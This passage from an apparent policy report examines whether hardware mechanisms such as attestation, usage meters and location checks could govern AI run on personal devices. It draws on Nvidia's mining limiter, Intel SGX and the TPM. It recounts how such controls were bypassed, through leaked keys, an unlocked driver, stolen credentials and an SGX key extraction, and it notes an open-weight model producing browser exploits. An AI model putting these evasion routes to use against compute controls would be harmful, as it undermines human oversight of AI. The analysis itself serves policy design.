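Someone patient could run larger jobs on a laptop. At 180 tokens a second, it would need at least 64 days to generate the billion tokens that the criminal group in the earlier example spent searching for security holes, and ten laptops would need about a week. But a model that fits on a laptop may not be good enough to find any. For its October 2026 report on exploits, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned security fixes that Mozilla had published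 but not yet sent to Firefox users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3's predecessors had hundreds of billions of parameters, far too many for a gaming card. But Epoch AI places GLM-5.3 only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, and small models tend to catch up with large ones.

Training a frontier model still takes a data centre, and so does running AI agents in very large numbers. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the AI chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models. One gaming graphics card can run a few agents based on a much weaker model, so running a million of them would take several hundred thousand PCs. Criminals have taken over that many machines before, to send spam or attack websites,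 but a network of hijacked PCs would be a slow and unreliable way to run a research programme.

Personal devices are therefore a serious gap in a policy that targets individual misuse, but a small one if the policy targets large-scale automation.

### The security these devices already have

| Feature | What it vouches for | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Secure Enclave, with App Attest | A genuine Apple device and an unmodified app | The owner, app developers |
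| Android key attestation | A key in secure hardware, and the state of the operating system | Banks, employers, app developers |
| Google's Play Integrity | A genuine app on an approved device | App developers |
| Microsoft's Pluton | The software that loaded when the PC started | The owner, employers |

The Secure Enclave is a small separate processor inside Apple's main chip. It checks the owner's face or fingerprint, limits passcode guesses and guards the keys to the stored data. Most of this protects the owner from thieves. App Attest helps developers by letting a server, such as a bank's, confirm that a request comes from the developer's real app on a real iPhone.

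Android key attestation works much like attestation on the H100. The phone's secure hardware creates a new key and signs a certificate for it, and the app's server can trace that certificate back to Google. The certificate also records the operating system version and whether the owner has unlocked the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. Unlocking the bootloader lets someone install a modified system.

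Google's Play Integrity combines this and other evidence into a simple verdict. A phone can fail for running an unapproved operating system, even one more secure than the original. Some hobbyists bypass the checks with signing keys leaked from phone makers, and Google revokes those keys when it finds them.

Microsoft first developed Pluton's approach for the Xbox console, to stop owners from running pirated games. On PCs, Pluton sits inside the main processor and can act as a TPM, the standard security module that records what software a computer loads. Owners can turn Pluton off on many machines, and some manufacturers ship it turned off.

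Each of the four mechanisms covers system startup, stored keys or app identity. They don't check the numbers that a graphics processor multiplies, so a phone can pass every check while running any model.

### How well apps use attestation

App developers have had years to adopt these features, but two large studies suggest that many use them badly or not at all. In *SafetyNOT* (2021), Muhammad Ibrahim, Abdullah Imran and Antonio Bianchi examined apps that used SafetyNet, the predecessor of Play Integrity. None used it entirely correctly, and more than half checked Google's verdict on the phone instead of sending it to a server. Anyone who controls the phone can alter such an app to accept every verdict, so the check doesn't stop the people it is meant to catch.

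In *KeyDroid* (2025), Jenny Blessing, Ross Anderson and Alastair Beresford studied how 490,119 Android apps use a more basic feature, the storage of keys in secure hardware. Among apps whose developers said they handled sensitive data, 56.3% did not use the secure hardware, and only about 5% used its strongest form, a security chip separate from the main processor.

These developers had a reason to get the checks right, since a mistake could expose their own customers. A developer who checks devices only because a regulator requires it would have less reason to be careful. Google and Apple could avoid many of the mistakes by building a check into their operating systems, but that would give two companies the job of policing what people compute.

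### Attesting to an open-weight model

For a government to verify which model a laptop was running, the operating system would have to hash every weights file as it loaded and include the result in a signed report. The graphics driver would have to reject weights that had not gone through this step. The computer would also have to prevent its owner from replacing the operating system or the driver, which means it would have to be locked as tightly as an iPhone. Today an owner can install Linux on most PCs and many Macs, and can run models with free programs that anyone may modify.

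Even on a locked computer, someone has to decide which model hashes are acceptable. A list of forbidden models would not work, because changing one parameter produces a new hash. A list of permitted models would have to keep up with Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models, many of them compressed or adapted copies of others. It would also stop students and researchers from running models they had just trained. The computer would also need a way to recognise weights, which the hardware processes as ordinary numbers, much like those in a video game or a weather simulation.

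The deeper problem is that nobody has anything to withhold from a person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. A bank can refuse to open an account on a phone that fails its check, and an iPhone can refuse to send data to an unapproved server, but this person already has the weights, the computer and the prompt, and doesn't need a response from anyone else. A government could create some leverage by requiring internet providers to refuse connections from computers that fail a check, but this would cut off hundreds of millions of older machines, and the model would still run offline.

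Attestation is more promising for closed models because their developers could withhold the decryption key from any device that failed a check, as they could with the TPU 8tx. The protection would last only until someone extracted the weights from one device. The weights would then spread like those of any open-weight model.

Apple has more control over iPhones than anyone has over PCs, because it reviews iPhone apps. It could reject any app that loads model weights from outside a permitted list. This might well stop casual misuse on phones, but anyone blocked on a phone could use a PC instead.

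### Metering a computer that also plays games

Like Petrie's licence blocks, a meter on a personal computer would have to cover every processor that can run a model. It would also have to distinguish AI from other computing. Games now use small neural networks to sharpen their images, so even a counter on the circuits designed for AI would register gaming.

Counting a device's total operations would provide very little information. A laptop that generates 180 tokens a second from the 3-billion-parameter example performs about 1.1 trillion operations a second, or 9 × 10^16 in a full day. An RTX 5090 can perform about 100 trillion ordinary graphics operations a second. At half that speed, three hours of gaming would take 5.4 × 10^17 operations, six times the laptop's total for a day. The laptop would have to run for about 3 million years to reach 10^26 operations.

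A meter would therefore need a very low limit to catch harmful use, and would then catch nearly every gamer too.

If one company controlled AI agents on ten million customers' phones, a regulator could ask that company for its records instead of metering each phone.

### Locating something people carry

Phones already determine their location well, but an owner can fake the result. Timing signed replies to a ping would help less than it does for a server, because home and mobile connections add delay. A round trip of 40 milliseconds shows only that the device is within 6,000 kilometres, assuming the signal could travel at the speed of light, and that is more than the distance from Singapore to Beijing.

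Even a correct location would be weak evidence of wrongdoing for a personal device. If an H100 sold to a Malaysian company turns up in Shenzhen, somebody has probably broken the law, but a laptop's owner may just be there on a business trip. The open-weight model on the laptop is also available in both countries.

False alarms would overwhelm the inspectors. About 1.5 billion PCs are in use. If one in a thousand stopped reporting in a month, as in the earlier example of exported GPUs, inspectors would have to look for 1.5 million machines, nearly all in separate homes and offices. The real rate would be far higher, since people leave old laptops in drawers for years.

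### More than a billion new devices a year

Industry analysts estimate that manufacturers shipped roughly 1.25 billion smartphones and 280 million PCs in 2025. Nvidia and Huawei should together make 7.4 million data-centre AI chips in 2026, on the estimates given earlier. Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, or 3.2 million a year at that rate. The total is 10.6 million AI chips, or about one for every 140 phones and PCs.

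Most phones and PCs are too weak to matter yet, but a rule for "all devices that run AI" would cover them too. A fault that disabled one device in a thousand would affect about 10,000 data-centre chips a year, whose owners employ engineers, compared with 1.5 million people if it occurred in personal devices.

People also replace devices slowly. They typically keep a phone for three or four years and a PC for five or six, and many devices then go to a second owner. If the CNAS timetable started in January 2027, most PCs would not have a new mechanism until between mid-2033 and the end of 2036. Meanwhile, older machines would keep getting better at AI because they could run newer models. In Botmonster Tech's report, RTX 3090s, a 2020 design, ran a model from November 2026.

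Software can reach devices already in use much faster than new hardware can. Apple and Google could send a new check to hundreds of millions of phones within weeks. The check would work on phones whose owners install updates and leave the manufacturer's software locks in place. That includes nearly everyone, but probably not the people a regulator is most worried about.

### What current rules leave out

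US export rules mostly don't cover personal devices because the devices have too little computing power. The AI accelerator in Apple's A17 Pro performs 35 trillion operations a second. If those operations use 8-bit numbers, its total processing performance (TPP) is 280, far below the lowest threshold. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI developers, has a TPP of about 2,000, but the exemption for chips not meant for data centres should cover it. The Spark has 128 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 in an H100 data-centre chip.

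The most powerful gaming cards are an exception. The RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700 and needs a licence for export to China. Read literally, the original text of the Chip Security Act would therefore require location verification for an RTX 5090 sold to a gamer in Germany.

Rules based on training computation miss the models too. Alibaba trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an older relative of Qwen4, on about 36 trillion tokens. The usual estimate is six operations per token for each parameter in use:

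6 × 3 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 6.5 × 10^23 operations

That is one-fifteenth of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Developers make small models capable partly by training them on far more text than would be efficient for a larger one. Epoch AI finds that recent open-weight models use about 20 times more data per parameter than an influential 2022 study recommended. Developers use this extra computation in training to reduce the amount needed each time someone runs the model. The training total is still far below the legal limits.

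### Privacy and the right to compute

The privacy objection is that a device that reports what its owner runs could later report much more. Apple faced this objection in August 2021, when it announced that iPhones would compare photos with a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to its servers. Critics warned that governments would press Apple to add other material to the list. Within weeks, researchers had made harmless pictures whose hashes matched those of different images. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. A list of forbidden AI models would work similarly, but its purpose would have much less public support.

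A hash of a public model reveals less than a photo, and a device could report only that it had found nothing forbidden. But the owner would have to trust closed software to report nothing else. People also use local models because they don't want to share their questions, such as those about their health or a legal problem. Apple's Private Cloud Compute offers some of that privacy on a server, but users have to trust Apple.

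Other critics argue that people who buy a computer should decide what it runs, and that a machine controlled by someone else's keys is not fully theirs. Montana put this view into law with its Right to Compute Act of 2025, which requires state and local limits on the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The act does not bind Congress, but similar state laws could make a national requirement harder to pass.

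Whoever issues the approvals can also shut out rivals. In 2023 Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let websites request proof that a visitor's browser and device were genuine. Browser makers and users protested that it could exclude independent browsers and operating systems, and Google dropped the idea within months. A check on all computation would likely meet far more resistance than this check on web browsing did.

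### Covering only high-memory desktops

Supporters of controls can reply that phones and cheap laptops need no mechanism. The most capable open-weight models need a lot of fast memory, and only a small share of personal computers have it. A rule could cover only machines with, say, 128 gigabytes or more of memory that the graphics processor can use. Apple, Nvidia and AMD design most of the chips for such machines, and in many of them the memory is soldered in place, so owners can't add more later. Some of these machines cost thousands of dollars, and a requirement to register them would affect few households.

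This version avoids most of the practical problems because the number of devices would be manageable, a desktop usually stays in one place, and the seller could record who bought it. The scheme would still not provide a way to prove which model is running, so it would probably produce a register of powerful machines with little information about how their owners use them.

The boundary would also be easy to get round. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) describes a test in which Axel Labs ran an open-weight model with 748 billion parameters on a single RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Most of the weights sat in the computer's ordinary DRAM. At four bits per parameter, all the weights would take up about 374 gigabytes, which an owner can buy as separate memory modules and plug into a workstation. Reading weights from DRAM limits the model's speed.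 If a model of this size used 20 billion parameters per token, a common desktop with a memory bandwidth of 90 gigabytes a second could produce at most 9 tokens a second. That is slow for a programmer waiting for an answer but acceptable for an agent that works overnight. To close this gap, the rule would have to cover memory modules or the workstations that accept many of them, and hospitals, film studios and engineering firms buy many of both.

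The threshold would become less effective as smaller models improve. The best model a 128-gigabyte laptop could run in 2024 was Llama 3 70B, which Gemma 4 31B now easily surpasses using about 20 gigabytes of memory. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold to cover a given capability, but each reduction would bring millions more ordinary computers under the rule. The narrow rule is therefore most defensible as a temporary measure that delays wide access to the largest open-weight models by perhaps a year or two.

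## Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, 2021 to 2022

Nvidia has already limited what people can compute with a gaming PC. From February 2021, it sold gaming cards that detected when their owners were mining Ethereum, the second most valuable cryptocurrency, and cut the mining speed roughly in half. Other programs were meant to run at full speed. No law required the limit, which Nvidia introduced because it wanted more of its cards to reach gamers.

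Ethereum miners competed to guess a number that the network would accept, and about every 13 seconds one of them won some of the currency. A graphics card's earnings depended on its hash rate, the number of guesses it made per second. In *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, Smith and Cutress (2021) put an RTX 3090's earnings at about $15 a day. Professional miners bought cards by the pallet, sometimes straight from distributors, and shops had few left to sell.

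### How the limit worked

Ethereum's designers had made mining depend on memory speed, so that specialised chips would have little advantage over ordinary graphics cards. Each guess read 8,192 bytes, in small pieces, from random places in a file of several gigabytes. An RTX 3090 can read 936 gigabytes a second, which gives:

936 billion bytes per second ÷ 8,192 bytes per guess ≈ 114 million guesses per second

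Smith and Cutress list 121 million for this card, probably because miners often run the memory above its standard speed. Memory therefore limited mining much as it limits decode, but mining read memory in an unusual pattern that was always the same.

Nvidia has not explained exactly what its driver looked for to detect mining. The company's announcement, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), mentions only "specific attributes" of the mining algorithm. According to TechPowerUp, Bryan Del Rizzo, a public relations director at Nvidia, told reporters that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit. In outline, signature checks made the card reject altered drivers or firmware.

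Nvidia also offered miners a separate product, the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP), but it was a poor substitute for a gaming card. The fastest version announced at launch made 86 million guesses a second on 320 watts, while an RTX 3080 gaming card made 98 million on 224 watts. The CMP also had no video outputs, so miners could not resell it to gamers.

### From launch to removal

The first card with the limit, the RTX 3060, went on sale on 25 February 2021. Within weeks, gaming and cryptocurrency sites reported that Chinese miners had broken the limit, but The Block's *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter* found no miner or pool operator who had seen a working method.

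Nvidia then broke the limit itself in mid-March by releasing a driver for software developers, version 470.05, that lacked part of the limiting code. The company said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but people already had copies. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) explains that Nvidia could not undo the mistake because the driver had a genuine Nvidia signature, which the cards accepted, and no expiry date. The damage was smaller than it might have been because the driver ran only on Windows and most industrial miners used Linux.

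Nvidia later reinstated the limit on the RTX 3060, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. In May 2021 it extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, and labelled their boxes "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that cards already sold would keep their full speed. Nvidia could hardly have limited those cards, since their owners could keep using older drivers.

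Mining software recovered the lost speed in stages. TechSpot reported that one free program reached about 70% of full speed on LHR cards during 2021. A version released on 24 November reached 72%, according to the mining pool 2Miners. Some miners installed a supposed unlocking tool that turned out to be malware.

On 23 February 2022, hackers broke into Nvidia's network. The company confirmed to SecurityWeek that the hackers had taken employees' credentials and proprietary information and had begun to leak it. A group called Lapsus$ claimed to have more than a terabyte of data and offered to sell a way to bypass the mining limit, according to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked*. It also threatened to sell or publish chip schematics and drivers unless Nvidia removed the limit from its cards, according to PC Gamer's *Hacker group threatens to release bypass of Nvidia's hash rate limiter*. At the time,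 nobody had confirmed that the bypass worked.

New mining software fully circumvented the limit in May 2022. In a test described in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*, it raised the speed of an RTX 3080 Ti from 77 million guesses a second to about 108 million. Two recent models with a revised version of the limit were still slow, but the software's developer soon announced that it had restored 90% of their speed too, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

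In the Merge on 15 September 2022, Ethereum changed to a system that needs no mining. A month later, Nvidia removed the limit in driver 522.25. The release notes did not mention the removal, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022), which suggested that Nvidia may have wanted to clear old stock. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) confirmed the removal with a test on a currency similar to Ethereum, but argued that this explanation was implausible because mining was no longer profitable at any speed.

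### Prices and supply

There is little evidence that the limit made cards cheaper or easier to find. *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns* (Wilson, 2022) covers resale prices of four models from June to September 2021, just after LHR cards reached the shops. The four models sold for 154% to 257% of their launch prices. When Ethereum's price rose by 1% in a day, the price of the RTX 3080 rose by 0.22% and that of the RTX 3060 Ti by 0.19%. The prices of the other two models, which gave miners less speed for their money, showed no clear link to Ethereum's. Wilson's hash rates are for cards without the limit, so the study is only indirect evidence of the limit's effect.

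Wilson's model does allow a rough estimate, though. Where miners set the price of a card, the model makes that price proportional to its hash rate. The RTX 3080 had a list price of $699, sold for $1,661 on average and earned $11.75 a day before electricity:

| Mining speed | Earnings per day | Price a miner would pay | Days to earn back the list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $11.75 | $1,661 | 59 |
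| 72% | $8.46 | $1,196 | 83 |
| 50% | $5.88 | $831 | 119 |

Even at half speed, an RTX 3080 was worth more to a miner than its $699 list price. A limit that worked perfectly would have lowered resale prices considerably, but miners would still have outbid anyone hoping to pay list price. At 72% of full mining speed, most of the pressure on prices returned. This fits a January 2022 Notebookcheck report that miners seemed content to keep buying LHR cards.

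Cryptocurrency prices apparently affected card prices much more than the limit did. The full unlock in May 2022 should have made LHR cards more attractive to miners and pushed card prices up. But card prices were already falling, and Tom's Hardware expected no change because an RTX 3080 Ti was by then earning miners only $3.50 a day.

The mining cards may have helped gamers a little. Smith and Cutress thought that some might contain chips with faulty video circuits, which Nvidia could not have sold to gamers anyway. If so, selling those cards to miners did not reduce the supply for gamers. But sales of mining cards fell sharply within a year. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) lists Nvidia's revenue from them as $155 million, $266 million, $105 million and $24 million in the four quarters from February 2021.

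### What carries over to AI

Nvidia's experience suggests that halving the speed of a profitable activity is a weak deterrent, because the owner can buy a second card or look for a way round the limit. The incentive to get round a limit would be larger with data-centre chips. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) gives a median price of $4.18 an hour for renting an H100 on one marketplace in May 2026. At that price, a limit that halved the chip's useful output would cost an owner who rented it out all year about $18,000, compared with about $2,100 for an RTX 3080 at 2021 earnings. RAND's proposal to cut an unlicensed GPU to 1% would deter use much better where arithmetic is the bottleneck, but it would make a workaround almost twice as valuable as a 50% limit would.

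One workaround was also enough to unlock a whole product line. Smith and Cutress predicted this at launch, writing that miners needed to hack only one driver to unlock every RTX 3060. Miners all over the world can therefore share the one-time cost of breaking such a limit. With Petrie's licence blocks, an attacker would instead have to alter thousands of circuits on each chip, unless the blocks shared a design flaw.

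The March 2021 driver shows that signatures, which stop outsiders from changing software, also make the maker's own mistakes permanent. Protection against installing older versions would not have completely solved this, because a card can detect that a driver is out of date only after its owner installs a newer one, and a miner with a working driver has no reason to do so. Expiring licences, as proposed for AI chips, would limit how long such a mistake lasts, but would also cut off honest owners who cannot renew.

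The theft exposed another weakness, which was that Nvidia kept the designs and credentials protecting the limit on its own network. A mechanism in AI chips would be a more valuable target, and the thief might be a government that would not want to publish what it found.

### What does not carry over

Mining was legal in most countries, and Nvidia had no power to punish an owner who restored a card's full speed. A government could fine a cloud company for removing a limit on its GPUs, or stop it from buying more. The company would have thousands of chips at a known address, and employees who might report it. Legal backing would make much less difference to smugglers, who already break the law, or to individuals with a gaming PC at home.

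Miners restored full speed with software alone, so the episode provides little evidence about how well a tamper-proof enclosure or a guarantee processor would resist an attacker who had to open the chip.

Nvidia also needed the limit only until mining became unprofitable or cards became plentiful. On cards made from late May 2021, mining software reached less than three quarters of full Ethereum mining speed for most of a year, which is respectable for a temporary measure. A similar result might be good enough for an AI limit meant only to delay access to some capability by a year. But most proposals require the mechanism to last for the life of the chip, and gaming cards from 2020 still run new AI models.

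Mining was also easier to recognize than AI work. Every Ethereum miner had to run the same algorithm and could not change the calculation much and still get paid, because the network rejected any other answer. Nvidia's limit targeted that algorithm, so it also slowed close relatives such as Ethereum Classic, but owners could mine many other currencies at full speed. AI developers, by contrast, can change the model's structure, the precision of the numbers or the order of the work and still end up with a useful model.

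Recent experiments show that a chip's built-in readings can be used to distinguish broad classes of work when nobody is disguising it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier trained on readings such as power and memory use from nine Nvidia GPUs, including gaming and laptop models. It separated AI training from everything else, including cryptocurrency mining, with 98.2% accuracy. It was much less reliable on the hardest cases of disguised training, and it wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that were not training. An inspector can follow up false alarms, but an automatic limit would slow the program at once. If ten million gaming PCs each ran one ordinary job a day, a 3% error rate would affect 300,000 of them daily. Classifiers trained on only one model of gaming card often did worse than chance on data-centre GPUs,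 so a limit would need separate testing on each model.

Some mining now resembles AI. Pearl, a currency whose mining software became public in May 2026, pays for multiplying matrices, the basic operation of a neural network. Basu estimates that its network has the capacity of about 320,000 GPUs, and found that the rental price of cheap GPUs rose 38% in the two weeks after the release. A limit that detected AI by its matrix multiplications would also restrict Pearl mining. For now, memory use can distinguish the two. The mining software used under 4 gigabytes and less than 30% of the memory bandwidth, and Basu expects a language model on the same card to use far more of both. But Pearl accepts any matrices within a set range, including ones from an AI model, so the same calculation could in principle be both mining and AI.

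Slowing AI work may be easier than detecting it. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated changes to an older Nvidia data-centre GPU, the A100. Adding delay to its L2 cache, a store of SRAM that the whole chip shares, cut the speed of a typical decode calculation by up to 80% and barely affected prefill. Shrinking the same cache slowed prefill much more than decode. The circuits would be tiny and no software could reach them, so such a limit would be much harder to defeat than Nvidia's. But they leave open what would trigger the slowdown. One option they discuss is a signed command from a trusted authority. The chip would then not need to detect AI work, but somebody outside would control its speed. Nvidia has already compared a built-in kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

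## Intel SGX: attestation that left personal computers

In 2015 Intel began building Software Guard Extensions (SGX) into its PC processors. SGX let a program run in a protected part of memory and prove to someone elsewhere that nobody had altered it. This would be more useful to a regulator than the start-up checks on today's PCs, because it covered the program that was running. Intel later removed SGX from its newer PC processors but kept it on servers.

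### What SGX could prove

SGX creates a small trusted execution environment called an enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, and no other program on the machine can read or change it, including the operating system. An enclave proved its identity to a distant server in five steps:

1. As the enclave loaded, the processor computed a hash of its code and starting data.
2. The processor put this hash in a report, along with the identity of the enclave's developer.
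3. A special enclave written by Intel checked the report and signed it with the machine's attestation key.
4. The distant server sent the signed report to Intel, which confirmed the signature and said whether the machine had known security flaws.
5. If the answer was satisfactory, the server sent the enclave a secret, such as a decryption key.

An enclave could in principle also have hashed a model's weights and included the result in its report. But early enclaves had only 128 megabytes of protected memory, far too little to hold a modern language model. Llama 3 8B needs about 4 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter. A model on the graphics card would have been outside SGX's protection.

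Intel also designed the signatures to protect privacy. In one mode, an observer could confirm that a genuine Intel processor had signed a report, but could not tell which one, or whether two reports came from the same machine. This would be a serious weakness in a register of AI chips, because someone with one stolen key could sign reports for thousands of nonexistent chips without anyone noticing that the signatures came from the same key.

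### Films and address books

Intel designed SGX partly to stop people copying films. CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only PC software licensed to play 4K Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. The licence required hardware protection during playback, and a moderator on CyberLink's forum said in 2021 that SGX was the only method available. The studios were using SGX to protect their films from the PC's owner, who is also the person a regulator would want to check.

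The messaging app Signal needs to find out which people in a user's address book also have the app, preferably without learning who those people are. Hashing the phone numbers doesn't hide them, because there are few enough possible numbers for someone to hash them all and compare. *Technology preview*, by Signal's founder (moxie0, 2017), proposed to "invert the traditional SGX relationship" by putting the enclave on Signal's server instead of the user's device. The user's phone checks the enclave's hash against Signal's published code before it sends any contacts. Apple's Private Cloud Compute later applied the same idea to AI.

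A server's operating system cannot read an enclave's memory, but it can see which parts the enclave uses, so encrypted memory alone was not enough to keep the contacts private. If the enclave looked up each contact in a list of Signal users, the locations it read would reveal the phone numbers. In Signal's 2017 design, the enclave therefore went through the entire list for every batch of requests and wrote a result whether or not it found a match. Signal's later post *Technology Deep Dive* describes the faster method that replaced this one. A mixture-of-experts model could leak information in a similar way, because the experts it reads depend on the user's text.

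Signal later used SGX to help users recover their data with a PIN (Cryptography Engineering, *A few thoughts about Signal's Secure Value Recovery*, 2020).

### What stopped working

Intel dropped SGX from its consumer processors with the 11th generation of its Core line. In *Rising to the Challenge*, Intel vice president Rao says only that the company had moved to "purpose-built security technologies" for PCs. Hackaday's *SGX Deprecation Prevents PC Playback Of 4K Blu-ray Discs* points to the many vulnerabilities researchers had found in SGX since 2015.

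New Intel PCs could no longer play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, although ordinary Blu-ray discs still worked. Older PCs could also lose Ultra HD playback if a new driver or version of Windows removed support for SGX. CyberLink's *Why can't I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies* advises customers to keep a processor from the 7th to the 10th generation and to check every update before installing it. In January 2024 CyberLink removed Ultra HD playback from new versions of PowerDVD 22, according to whatever_gong82's forum post *If you own PowerDVD 22 Ultra, Cyberlink has removed 4K UHD Blu-ray*.

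The older machines also depended on Intel to verify their reports. Intel's *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID* states that Intel shut down the original verification service on 2 April 2025 because many of the products that used it were no longer supported. The hardware could still sign reports, but Intel would no longer verify them. Intel also expects to stop updating the Windows versions of its SGX software by the end of 2026.

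A government that wanted attestation on personal computers would need both a feature in the chip and somebody to run the verification service and issue security updates for as long as people used the machines, which can be ten years or more. The film studios could not make Intel do this through their licence terms. A law might, but it would also have to cover the case where the manufacturer goes out of business.

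On servers, by contrast, Intel expanded SGX from its entry-level chips to its main Xeon line, as CRN's *Intel Xeon Ice Lake CPUs To Get SGX With Expanded Security Features* reported. Intel says it has no plans to drop SGX from that line. According to CyberInsider, Signal's contact discovery runs in SGX on Microsoft's Azure servers.

### How long security fixes took

When someone finds a flaw in SGX, Intel usually fixes it with new microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor. On PCs that used Intel's original verification service, the processor had to load this microcode before deriving its attestation keys at start-up. Microcode from a Windows update loaded too late to restore the machine's trusted status, so the fix had to come in an update to the BIOS, the PC's start-up firmware. The manufacturer had to test that update for each model, and the owner usually had to install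 it by hand.

Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues' 2022 study *SoK*, better known as SGX.Fail, measured how long six manufacturers took to release microcode fixes for six well-known flaws. The researchers searched every BIOS update they could find from these companies and identified about 173,000 microcode updates, of which roughly 5,300 were the first fix for one of the flaws on a particular product. HP was the fastest, with a median of 25 days after a flaw became public, and Lenovo was the slowest, with a median of 125. The median manufacturer took 52 days.

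The true delays were longer, because the researchers counted only products that eventually received a fix and measured when manufacturers published the updates, not when owners installed them. For ordinary software, they cite a study in which almost 79% of security flaws had a fix by the day they became public.

A service that accepted only fully updated machines would have shut out many honest users. Between May 2018 and November 2020, flaws of this kind became public on five dates. If a manufacturer took 52 days to release a fix each time, its customers would have failed the check for 260 days, more than a quarter of that period, even if they installed every update on the day it appeared.

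PowerDVD avoided this problem by accepting machines that Intel had marked as out of date. The researchers used one of these machines to obtain disc keys, which defeated the purpose of requiring SGX.

Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep transactions private, accepted only machines that Intel rated as trusted. Two months after a flaw became public on 9 August 2022, Intel still gave affected machines that rating. It had planned to keep doing so until March 2023 to give manufacturers time to release updates. Every machine in the network held the same master key, which could decrypt every private transaction since the chain began. Researchers joined the network with an affected server and extracted the key.

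The network stopped accepting new machines on 4 October, and Intel brought its deadline forward to 29 November for some platforms. The developers estimated that 4% of machines registered before October were potentially vulnerable, according to the researchers' website, SGX.Fail (*How Stuff Gets eXposed*). Nobody can be certain whether someone else had already taken the key.

After every serious flaw, an AI regulator would face the same choice between rejecting honest companies' chips until they had the fix and accepting reports that a cheat might have forged. Data centres should find it easier than home users to install the fix, because they have staff to update firmware. Intel has also changed its newer attestation system so that an operating system can install the fix and restore a machine's trusted status.

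### The TPM is common, but few outsiders ask it anything

Unlike SGX, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the standard security module for PCs, is in most recent computers because Microsoft made version 2.0 a requirement for Windows 11. Hackaday's *Forced E-Waste PCs and the Case of Windows 11's Trusted Platform* (2025) calls this a new kind of "hard" requirement for Windows.

As a PC starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it and adds the hash to a record in the TPM. Later software can add to this record but can't erase it. The TPM can sign the record together with a random number from a remote server, much as an H100 signs its measurements.

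There seem to be no published figures on how often TPMs are used to prove anything to outsiders. Much of their work is local, such as protecting the key to an encrypted disk. Campaigners against copy protection have claimed that most big streaming services use the TPM to decrypt films, but Garrett (2025) disputes this in *The GPU, not the TPM, is the root of hardware DRM*. Employers can use TPM reports to check company laptops, whose software they install themselves. Checking a stranger's PC is harder, because thousands of combinations of hardware and firmware produce different records.

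Online games are the clearest example of large-scale checks on strangers' PCs. Xbox Wire's *Building a Trusted Gaming Future* (2025) explains that ordinary security features are not enough, because cheaters install the cheating software themselves and turn off the protections. Call of Duty therefore requires a TPM and Secure Boot, which blocks unapproved start-up software. Black Ops 7 players who fail the check lose access to some modes, including ranked matches. In Modern Warfare 4 they cannot play online, according to Activision's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) 2.0 and Secure Boot for Call of Duty*.

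The game's publisher can enforce this because players need its servers. But old firmware causes the same problem it did for SGX. PCs with certain AMD firmware fail until their owners update it, and Activision acknowledges that some motherboards may not yet have a suitable update.

Software can also undermine a TPM's reports even when the chip works correctly. *TPMSpy* (2026) tested how Linux systems used the TPM across major releases of systemd, a common start-up program, from 2020 to 2025. The researchers ran each version in a virtual machine, recorded everything it sent to a simulated TPM, and compared this with the log a verifier would see. They found an inconsistency that made remote attestation ineffective for some computers with encrypted disks. A regulator that relied on TPMs would have to look for such mistakes in every operating system it accepted.

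### From programs to whole machines in the cloud

SGX usually required developers to split a program into protected and unprotected parts. Intel's newer Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) instead protect a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that a cloud customer rents. Customers can move existing programs into it with few changes. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft, Google, IBM and Alibaba would offer TDX, often as a simple setting. AMD sells a similar feature. But the protected area now contains a whole operating system, so there is much more code that could have a flaw.

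SGX is still used for single applications. In its latest security report, Intel (2026) lists both SGX and TDX, along with TDX Connect, which extends TDX's protection to devices such as GPUs. Nvidia's confidential computing provides equivalent protection on the GPU itself.

There is better evidence that confidential computing is available than that customers use it. Google's private AI service has used protected AMD servers since November 2025, and more than 100,000 GPUs run Nvidia's location software, which relies on confidential computing. These GPUs produce signed reports in working data centres, but that does not show that customers run their models in confidential mode. Their number is also less than 2% of the 5.9 million GPUs that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026.

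Attestation suits the cloud because both the provider and the customer want it to work. A provider caught cheating one customer would lose many others too.

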